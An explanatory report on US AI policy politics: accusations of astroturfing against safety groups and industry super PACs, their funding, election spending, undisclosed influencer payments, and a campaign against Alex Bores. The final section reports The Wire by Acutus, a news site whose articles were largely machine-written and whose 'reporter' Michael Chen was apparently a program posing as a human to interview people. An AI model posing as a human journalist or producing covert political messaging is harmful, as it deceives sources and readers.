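# Industry super PACs and the astroturfing counter-charge in US AI policy

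## What is astroturfing, and why were AI safety groups accused of it?

Astroturfing means making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people, usually by hiding the sponsor. Two camps in US AI politics accuse each other of it. AI safety groups want the government to regulate the most advanced AI systems because they believe these systems could do catastrophic harm. Their critics, many of them in or close to the technology industry, have said for years that a few billionaires manufacture the groups' apparent public support. In 2025, safety advocates began making the same accusation against the AI industry, whose investors and executives were by then spending very large sums on American elections.

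### What counts as astroturfing

Astroturfing is named after AstroTurf, a brand of synthetic grass. In 1985, the story goes, Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas received a flood of letters against his plan to raise taxes on alcohol, and remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) retells the story and asks what was fake about the letters. The alcohol lobby might have written and posted them all, paid other people to do so, or drafted letters that real citizens then signed. Researchers still disagree about what counts as astroturfing. Alloing and colleagues collected 2,120 articles that mention the term and found only 41 devoted to analysing the practice, with no settled definition among them. Most of the field does agree that astroturfers intend to make grassroots support look larger than it is.

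They propose judging the sponsor and the public separately. A sponsor is "sincere" if it presents itself openly as the sponsor. A public is "authentic" if its members are who they appear to be and nobody is paying them. Friends of Glass calls itself a movement of European citizens who like glass bottles, but a public relations agency runs it for the bottle manufacturers. Its supporters are real people whom the agency misled. When Amazon employees supposedly tweeted against unionisation, the sponsor was obvious, but the employees' authenticity was doubtful. Bell Canada failed both tests in 2014 and paid a fine after it encouraged its staff to post online comments supporting its new apps and hid its own role.

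The sociologist Edward Walker, who studies consultancies that mobilise the public for paying clients, gave a more practical definition in an interview with the political scientist Henry Farrell. He counts a campaign as astroturfing if it has any one of three features: heavy incentives to take part, a claim of mass support that conceals a single sponsor or a small group of them, or outright forgery or misrepresentation. Working Families for Wal-Mart, a front group from about 2005, qualified because it misrepresented its funding, which came only from Wal-Mart. A paid organiser is weak evidence of astroturfing because, as Walker also warned, real grassroots movements need money, staff and some structure too. He said the picture of citizens rising up unprompted "has always been something of a myth".

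Scholars also differ on whether a group of sincere believers can be astroturf. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* reserves the term for centrally coordinated disinformation campaigns whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. Lyon and Maxwell use it more broadly in *Astroturf*, an economic study of corporate lobbying. In their model, a firm covertly subsidises a group that already shares its views, so that the group lobbies when it normally would not. If the firm pays openly to change what the group does, they call it a "bear hug". The difference matters for AI policy because most of the accusations there concern real organisations with rich donors.

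None of these definitions covers open lobbying. A company that sends lobbyists to Congress under its own name is not astroturfing, and neither is a political committee that lists its donors and puts its name on its advertisements, however much it spends. Alloing and colleagues note that a politician who writes disinformation under his own name is not astroturfing either.

### Super PACs, nonprofits and dark money

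Much of the money in this dispute moves through two kinds of organisation. One is the super PAC, a political committee that may accept unlimited contributions from individuals, companies and unions to pay for independent political activity, as *Registering as a Super PAC* explains. That guide comes from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance. Super PACs may not give money to federal candidates or coordinate advertising with them, and they must report their donors. They emerged in 2010, after the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision and related litigation.

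A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may engage in politics within limits and need not name its donors. It can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as its donor. The original source of the money may therefore remain undisclosed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* cautions.

In the 2024 presidential election, for example, a donor who wanted to help Kamala Harris could give to Future Forward USA Action, a nonprofit that did not disclose its donors. The nonprofit passed more than $260 million to its affiliated super PAC, FF PAC, according to Sludge (2025), a news site that covers money in politics. A viewer who saw one of the super PAC's advertisements could look up its filings, but for that money they would find only the nonprofit's name, not the names of its donors.

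Dark money is political spending whose original donors the public cannot trace. Petry (2026), in *Dark Money Strategies Evolve to Keep Funders Hidden*, puts it at $1.9 billion or more on federal races in the 2024 cycle, nearly double the 2020 record. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Dark Money on TV in the 2024 Elections* classifies many super PACs as "partial-disclosure" groups because they name their donors but accept dark money from some of them. Dark money overlaps with astroturfing but is not the same thing, because an advertisement from an obscure committee can hide its funders without pretending to come from a group of ordinary citizens.

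Three tests separate the various complaints:

- **Is the sponsor disclosed?** The sponsor here is the original donor, so a super PAC with a nonprofit's name in its filings passes only in part.
- **Is the claimed public support real?** The members, letter-writers or commenters should exist, hold the views they express and say so if someone is paying them. A campaign that claims no popular following has nothing to fake.
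- **Does the message state the sponsor's actual aim?** A committee can name every donor and still advertise on a subject that has nothing to do with why they gave.

The first two tests follow Alloing and colleagues' distinction between sponsor and public. The third goes a little beyond the usual definitions of astroturfing, but Friends of Glass shows why it belongs with the other two. Its supporters thought they were helping the planet, when the manufacturers wanted to sell bottles.

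### The charge against the safety groups

The accusation was at first about influence inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the grant-making organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Fortune (2023), summarising Politico's report, described the influence as covert and relayed critics' fear that the fellows' network was pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks and neglect other concerns.

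The Washington Examiner's later article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, focused on the Horizon Institute, the nonprofit that placed the fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has argued that the institute's fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. This is a serious complaint about conflicts of interest, but not about astroturfing, since a fellow in a Senate office does not pose as a mass movement. Stretton also described the fellows as the AI *industry's* people in Congress, and Fortune's summary stressed Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics in 2023 could see the safety donors and the AI companies as a single interest.

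Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, extended the charge of astroturfing to public opinion. Her Techdirt article on that year's "AI panic", *2023*, traced the open letters on AI risk to their funders. One letter, from the Future of Life Institute, asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Weiss-Blatt pointed out that nearly 90% of the institute's funds came from Elon Musk. She also noted that many signatories did not think AI threatened human existence and signed to draw attention to other risks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the concern was manufactured, because it suggests that people with their own reasons for worry signed a donor-funded letter.

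Weiss-Blatt then mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, the risk that it could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, who was later convicted of fraud. Her total exceeds $1 billion. She explained in a post on X that two earlier summaries of public data had come to $500 million and $883 million, and that neither included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it gave her totals of about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute's money therefore makes up between two fifths and three fifths of the total, depending on the summary used.

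OpenAI's version of the charge involved a different billionaire, Elon Musk. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy interrupted dinner at the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, to serve him with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode, which then had three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. It had also worked on SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. OpenAI wanted Calvin's private communications about SB 53, among other things.

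Calvin made this public on 10 October, after the bill had become law, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied the same day. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Kwon called subpoenas a standard way of gathering information in litigation. He said that Encode's support for Musk, together with funding that it had not "fully disclosed", raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". He wanted to know whether Encode was working with third parties that had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. OpenAI also pursued several other small groups that had criticised its restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the company's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, described the purpose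 as exposing conflicts of interest.

Encode answered that Musk did not fund it and that it would therefore hand over no documents. Tyler Johnston, the founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, said he would happily have answered the question about Musk with "man I wish", but that OpenAI instead demanded what amounted to a list of everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring. OpenAI produced little evidence for the Musk theory, and one of its senior staff, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Still, Encode ruled out only one donor, and it would have to list its actual donors to resolve Kwon's complaint about incomplete disclosure.

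The following month, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had paid to make them distrust it. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the evidence Sacks used. He relied on Weiss-Blatt's research for the funding, and for its effect he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

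### From concentrated money to manufactured opinion

A better argument than the slogan is that concentrated funding can mislead journalists and legislators, who judge how widely people hold a concern partly by how many separate voices express it. If a handful of donors fund hundreds of organisations, the number of voices reflects the donors' priorities, and a legislator who hears from twenty groups may be hearing from two or three philanthropists. Press coverage of those groups then reaches people who have never heard of the donors and shapes what they fear. All of this can happen without anyone lying. Lyon and Maxwell's model lends the argument some support, because in it a subsidy makes lobbying less informative even though the subsidised group agrees with its sponsor from the start. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the "inflated ecosystem" is a "top down" movement and not a grassroots one.

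But the subsidy in that model is covert, and Weiss-Blatt built her totals from what she calls publicly available data. She may have missed some grants, but the ones she counted are poor evidence of concealment because they were public. The $1 billion covers efforts to study the risk as well as reduce it, including university laboratories and technical research, some of it inside AI companies, so it is not the cost of a publicity campaign.

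The last step in Sacks's argument, from the groups to the public, is the weakest. He compared attitudes to AI in China and the United States, but the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, any of which could explain the gap. The comparison doesn't show that American opinion moved with the spending, or that people who saw the groups' material came to fear AI more than people who did not. Sacks would have needed evidence of one or the other to show that donors caused American distrust.

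Open Philanthropy's reply to Sacks was mainly about the organisation's aims. A spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had drastically improved human well-being, and that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also carried unprecedented risks, which leaders across the political spectrum recognise. This answers the claim that the organisation funds hostility to technology, but it doesn't address the concentration of funding or whether grants changed public opinion.

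Coefficient Giving has estimated that philanthropists gave some $9–15 billion to reducing climate risk in 2023, about twenty times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety and security in one year, which gives no reason to think that Weiss-Blatt's total is too high.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a well-known blog on effective altruism, disputed the inference behind the accusation. In reply to the suggestion of central coordination, he called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt made out. Hundreds of groups can share a vocabulary and a funder without taking orders. His more damaging point was that the public worries about cheating, bias and job losses much more than the extinction scenarios that preoccupy the donors. If the donors' money had created the public's fears, one would expect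 those fears to match their own. A defender of Sacks could reply that the money spread a general unease, which people then attached to whatever was closest to them, but that claim is much vaguer and harder to test. Adelstein added that the agreement of some wealthy people about a risk is no argument against it. That is true, but it bears on whether AI is dangerous, not on whether the campaigns about it are open with the public.

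By the spring of 2026, the accusation had come to include a commercial motive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the claim that safety groups promote regulation that would favour Anthropic, an AI company whose early investors included Moskovitz and Tallinn. This charge falls under the third test, because it alleges that the groups' stated aim conceals another. Anthropic says that effective governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

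### The accusation changes direction

In August 2025 Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched a campaign for light regulation under a single national rulebook. Its backers include the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Like the safety groups, the network had a few very rich donors and a cluster of connected organisations, so safety advocates could ask it the question that Kwon had put to Encode. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* covered the people involved as well as the money. It described a network of former staff of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, who were campaigning against AI laws with methods that the cryptocurrency industry had pioneered.

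Sacks made the reversal easier. He had objected to billionaires' money in the AI debate, but after leaving his White House post he endorsed the Innovation Council, a pro-Trump group running a $100 million campaign on his side of that debate. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* describes the group as an arm of the AI industry's election effort.

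The two charges differ in their targets, however. Sacks and Weiss-Blatt were attacking organisations that claim to speak for a public concern. Leading the Future calls itself "a national political operation", and its super PACs must report their donors. Advocates therefore had to base their astroturfing charge on the nonprofit attached to the super PACs and on people who repeated the industry's message without saying who had paid.

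## Who funds the industry's super PACs, and how did they spend the money?

Four people supplied almost all of the money that Leading the Future's super PACs have reported to the FEC. The network spent more on a House primary in Manhattan than on any other race, and that campaign shaped the network's reputation more than anything else.

### The model: Fairshake

At its launch, the network announced a budget of $100 million. It promised to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the AI industry back, starting in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (2025). Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican who is chief executive of Targeted Victory and former digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, and Josh Vlasto, a Democrat who worked for Senator Chuck Schumer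 and Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. They said "a vast force" was trying to slow AI down and called their own side "the counterforce".

Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose method Leading the Future copied. Fairshake raises a very large fund, spends it against a few candidates who want strict rules for crypto, and supports allies in both parties. In 2024 it spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York, according to *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026). All three lost, and Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital coins with a value pegged to an ordinary currency. Andreessen Horowitz had been one of Fairshake's largest donors.

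Leading the Future's main committee collects large donations and passes money to two other committees that buy advertisements, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that each received $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026. Each then received $10 million in the second quarter. In mid-October 2026, a third committee, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favour data centres. The main committee also gave $5 million to its nonprofit, Build American AI, and the network helped fund a PAC supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

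### Money received and money announced

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in technology writer Molly White's tracker of federal filings, lists the main donations. The news site NOTUS also reports donations made directly to the party committees.

| Donor | Committee | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
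| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| Ron Conway, technology investor | Think Big | $500,000 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, the company of Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | American Mission | $250,000 |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |

This comes to about $75.9 million, 99% of it from the first four donors. The tracker's total for the network is $80.8 million, but it appears to count $5 million twice, once when the main committee received it and again when Think Big did.

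The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, while its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. By April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million for itself and its affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is about $64 million more than the super PACs have reported receiving.

A missing donation probably explains part of the gap. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and told the New York Times in February that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but it did not. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). He wrote that he felt terrible about how much the super PAC had distracted people at the company. OpenAI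 says that no outside political group speaks for it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from employees, citing internal messages. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

Even if the $140 million includes the Brockmans' second gift, about $39 million remains unexplained. Some of it may be other pledges, and some may have gone directly to Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

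According to the tracker, the network spent $37.6 million on 50 races. Half of the money supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats, and almost all of the remaining $8.2 million paid for attacks on one man.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores joined the New York State Assembly in 2023 after working at several technology companies, including Palantir, a data-analysis firm. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which would make developers of the most advanced AI models write safety plans and report serious incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan that Jerry Nadler was giving up.

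Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on 17 November. In a statement carried by Newsio (2025), the network said that bills like the RAISE Act "threaten American competitiveness" and undermine national security. Bores replied that he had a master's degree in computer science and nearly a decade in the industry, and that if the network's backers feared regulators who knew the business, they were "telling on themselves". That same morning, he was using the attack to raise money. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of the large technology companies, said the same day that the attacks would strengthen his reputation as a champion of AI safety.

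The advertisements that followed attacked Bores for his work at Palantir and tied him to the company's work for federal immigration enforcement, a damaging association in a Manhattan Democratic primary. They had little to do with competitiveness or AI safety. Bores said that he had left Palantir over the immigration work. His supporters pointed out that Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, had co-founded the company, although his $250,000 went to American Mission, not to Think Big, which paid for the attacks. Leading the Future had given its real objection to Bores in a press statement. The advertisements still fail the third test, whether the message states the sponsor's actual aim, because a voter who saw only them would not have learned that the sponsor's concern was AI regulation.

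The network's positive advertisements could be just as uninformative. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 presenting the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit reference to AI in the advertisement, only a line about technology investment to "defeat China".

Public First, the rival pro-safety network, spent more supporting Bores than the industry network spent opposing him, but published totals for the race differ. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records for The Intercept, puts the two networks' combined spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), an article for The Next Web, gives more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million from Public First for him, or roughly $23.1 million in total. Other counts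 of the spending against him fall between $8 million and $8.2 million, so the totals almost certainly differ because of Public First's spending. Subtracting $8.1 million from The Intercept's total leaves $13.2 million for Public First.

The filings don't show which is right. Public First's Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC, took in about $13.3 million from its own network in the second quarter and had $1.3 million left at the end, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It therefore spent at least $12 million that quarter, but that total covers all its races and excludes earlier spending. A range of $13–15 million is as precise as these figures allow.

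*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher figure for Bores, $19 million, which includes spending by every pro-safety super PAC, not only Public First's. *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026) reports that the Guardrails Alliance, which is separate from Public First, had raised $5 million and began advertising for Bores five days before the vote. The group had less than $400,000 left at the end of June, so its spending could account for most of the difference.

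On any of these counts, AI groups spent at least one and a half times as much to elect Bores as to defeat him. But Bores came second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, had contributed $10 million to help him.

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so his victory was not a defeat for AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies he believed were behind the spending that he would not take his cues from either.

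Leading the Future has since said it supports the RAISE Act, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. The final law copies much of its text from California's SB 53, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so a company that already complies in California has little more to do. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CNBC attributes the campaign against Bores largely to his support for the stricter version.

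That explanation is plausible, but by the time the network was attacking Bores in the primary, the stricter version of his bill had been replaced by a law the network could accept. It spent little or nothing against Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same bill. The most likely reason for the difference is that Bores had led the effort and the network wanted other legislators to notice what happened to him.

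### Meta's committees in the states

Meta separately put $65 million into two super PACs focused on state politics to counter what it considered a flood of burdensome state AI bills, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). The American Technology Excellence Project received $45 million, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California) received $20 million.

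The California committee has done surprisingly little for its size. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a campaign-spending tracker, listed it as dormant in June 2026. Its clearest contribution to the November election was $602,000 for Proposition 1, a bond measure for veterans' and affordable housing, according to *Top Contributor Lists* (2026) from the FPPC, the state's campaign-finance regulator. The lists also name Meta as the committee's top donor. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $500,000 to the Proposition 1 campaign. Supporting a popular housing measure might win a company goodwill in the state capital, but the committee's declared purpose is to elect candidates friendly to technology.

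Meta also worked through committees that didn't carry its name. Meta and Google put more than $10 million into California Leads, which the Phoenix Project, a group critical of technology money in politics, ranks among the industry's most successful political organisations in the state. The Phoenix Project says the industry has succeeded locally by backing candidates with deep roots in their communities and obscuring the connection to technology companies. Outside California, Meta's committees included Forge the Future, for state races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, in Illinois. The June tracker put direct election spending by all of Meta's committees at only $1.9 million. It also called the American Technology Excellence Project dormant, but that committee passed $6 million to other political organisations, according to ProPublica.

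### The November results

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost. But a super PAC can produce a record like that by choosing candidates who would win anyway, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows for Fairshake. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 of the 2026 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side. Sherrod Brown, whose 2024 defeat had established Fairshake's reputation, won a Senate seat in Ohio despite $64 million of crypto spending against him.

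Leading the Future spent far more cautiously in the general election than in the spring. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis. Sledge found that only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data-centre buildout.

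The network's final general-election spending was about $10 million. Most of the candidates it supported were in safe seats, but almost half the money went to its one large risk, the Senate race in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million there supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, though a later count puts the figure at $5.2 million. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", defeated Graham.

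Stan reports that Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million. Citation Needed's tracker lists no cash remaining, but that is hard to reconcile with the $34 million the network reported in October.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Voters had turned against data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. The effect of the AI money itself is harder to judge, because half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans in a year when Republicans did badly, and most Republicans whom Public First backed in close races lost too. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines AI spending with crypto spending, which was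 far larger. It reports that the side the two industries backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but most of the $74.7 million spent on those losses came from crypto.

### Did the crypto method fail?

Piper argued the day before the New York primary that it already had. In her view, Fairshake succeeded because most voters don't pay attention to cryptocurrency, so a super PAC can punish a candidate for opposing the industry without starting a public argument about it. But Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI, so an attack funded by AI executives draws attention to the subject and makes the target better known. She called Leading the Future a bet against AI's importance by many of the people building AI.

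Bores's campaign is the best evidence for this. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...". In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after attacking AI super PACs and defying White House pressure to drop a transparency bill. The network's donors and managers also seem to have had doubts, given Brockman's withdrawal and its caution in the autumn. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

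But Bores's rise doesn't show how much a backlash helped him, because he also had at least $13 million of friendly advertising, and any candidate might climb in the polls with that much help. Some of that money was arguably part of the backlash, since Public First might have spent much less on him if nobody had attacked him. Still, a target without a wealthy ally could do far worse. Piper's premise about voters is also only partly right. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

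The opposing view is that the money was aimed at other politicians, so Bores's vote share is the wrong measure. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the PACs' strategies are partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". In his account, Leading the Future's message was that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. The choice of Bores over Lasher as a target fits this account. After the primary, The New Republic reported similar fears about the effect on politicians. An ambitious state legislator might reasonably conclude that sponsoring a bill is not worth facing $8 million of attacks, even if the attacks gain him some admirers.

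Successful deterrence is hard to detect because it consists of bills that nobody introduces. Those who believe the spending deterred legislators can point to Fairshake's experience after 2024, and Piper herself thinks Fairshake probably made many candidates hesitant to propose crypto regulation. For AI, they can cite a plausible motive and some reported fears, but no named legislator who dropped a bill because of what happened to Bores. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, told CNBC that he was seeing more AI bills in Congress. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and bills in Congress are weak evidence about state legislators, whom the campaign was more likely to frighten. Kovacevich also noted that Public First had sent legislators the opposite signal, that they could count on its support.

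Comparing AI bills in state legislatures before and after the campaign, especially in states where sponsors were planning to run for Congress, would provide better evidence than either side has offered. White argues that the crypto PACs had leverage largely because lawmakers feared their dominance, and that the November losses have greatly weakened that leverage. Leading the Future never had a record of victories like Fairshake's to lose, but it still has $20 million that it could spend against another candidate as a warning to others.

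## Did the industry's network hide its sponsors or fake public support?

Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors, so the case against the network is mainly about Build American AI, the nonprofit attached to them, and the contractors it hired. In the first half of 2026, journalists and a watchdog group reported on its supporter list, its payments to influencers, a machine-written news site and a set of fake accounts on X. The network has blamed contractors for the news site and the fake accounts.

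### The supporter list

Build American AI says it has signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates, and Leading the Future's leaders later put the number close to a million. Most of them probably came from advertisements that asked people to help American AI "beat China" by giving their contact details. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* traced these advertisements using data from Google and Meta. By the start of March they had received 10–12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000, or roughly a dollar per advocate. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about the campaign.

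Many of the people on the list appear to be real, and advertising for supporters is normal in politics, but it is less clear what they agreed to. Someone who gives an email address to support beating China has not obviously endorsed pre-emption, a federal law that would override state laws on AI. Some of the advertisements could have attracted people who wanted more regulation. One said that "Congress must act now", but the letter Build American AI drafted for supporters to send asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

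A list like this can be useful even if few people on it do anything. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, created a nonprofit called Stand With Crypto, which graded candidates, set up local chapters and took its advocates to the Capitol at least four times. Politicians then found it harder to dismiss crypto policy as the concern of a few executives, and journalists who doubted that "crypto voters" existed had to mention the group's membership figures. Build American AI seems to have planned something similar. Transformer obtained a questionnaire in which Build American AI asked candidates for their views on AI policy.

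Brad Carson of Public First Action called the list "vaporware", software that a company announces but never delivers. That may be unfair to the people who signed up, but Build American AI would need to show that a good number of them write, call or turn up before it could reasonably describe the list as "grassroots".

### The influencers

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Lorenz had been offered money to take part herself. The agency SM4 was running the campaign for Build American AI. According to Lorenz's account, quoted in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, an SM4 staff member told her that the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress as a danger to Americans' safety and well-being.

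The campaign had started with lifestyle influencers promoting the American AI industry, according to the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a campaign finance watchdog. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) describes the videos as undisclosed advertising and says the contractors sought out "left-of-center" influencers. Those influencers' followers would probably have distrusted a message from a group tied to Andreessen Horowitz, an obvious reason to leave the sponsor out.

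This fails the disclosure test and makes a paid message look like a creator's own opinion. The link to the network is well documented. SM4 said it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with either organisation and had not funded or otherwise supported them.

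### The Wire by Acutus

A week before Lorenz's article appeared, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project published *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026), an investigation of a news site called The Wire by Acutus. A reporter named Michael Chen had emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen would only conduct the interview in writing, and searches turned up no such person connected with the site.

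Acutus launched in late December 2025 and had published 94 articles, with no bylines or named editors, when Johnston ran them all through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. Pangram classified 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and three articles as human-written.

The site's own code provided better evidence than the detectors, which make mistakes. In the file that Acutus sends to every visitor's browser, Johnston found an editing form with a box for "AI Background Context", a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and references to an "AI interviewer". A public database recorded how the operators had edited each article. They typically spent 44 seconds dealing with problems raised by an automated reviewer, and published 10 seconds later. The reviewer judged overall that 42 of the 94 articles needed revision, but the operators published them anyway. "Michael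 Chen" was almost certainly a program too. At least one expert, the Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, seems to have answered its questions believing he was helping independent journalists.

Johnston had much weaker evidence about who was behind the site, but he suspected Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Only four posts on X had linked to Acutus, and the firm's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. Several articles favoured the interests of Novus clients, and one quoted Hynes. Novus also listed Targeted Victory, Moffatt's consulting firm, as a client, and Johnston used this to link Acutus to Leading the Future.

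Each step is plausible, but a client list doesn't show who paid for an article. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI. Others promoted drug companies, the natural-gas industry and Republican Senate candidates, so Acutus looks more like a service for many clients than an outlet built for Leading the Future. Johnston hedged his conclusion with "if I'm right". He had a personal stake, since OpenAI had demanded his group's records and an anonymous account had been attacking him.

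Leading the Future made the connection much stronger in its reply by conceding that one of its contractors had used Acutus, which Johnston had been able to show only indirectly. The network said that it had not known about the platform and did not use it, but that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had therefore ended the vendor's engagement. The statement, which Obsolete reproduces, doesn't identify the vendor or the articles. It also doesn't confirm the claim in Johnston's headline that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site.

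Very few people seem to have read Acutus directly. But its operators offered the articles free to other publishers and set the site up for AI systems to read, so its claims could have reached more people than its traffic suggests. Its reporting could also harm the people it covered, even if nobody read the articles. One article attacked John Sherman, a safety advocate who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus reported that it had contacted every listed client of his unrelated video business to ask whether they would keep working with him.

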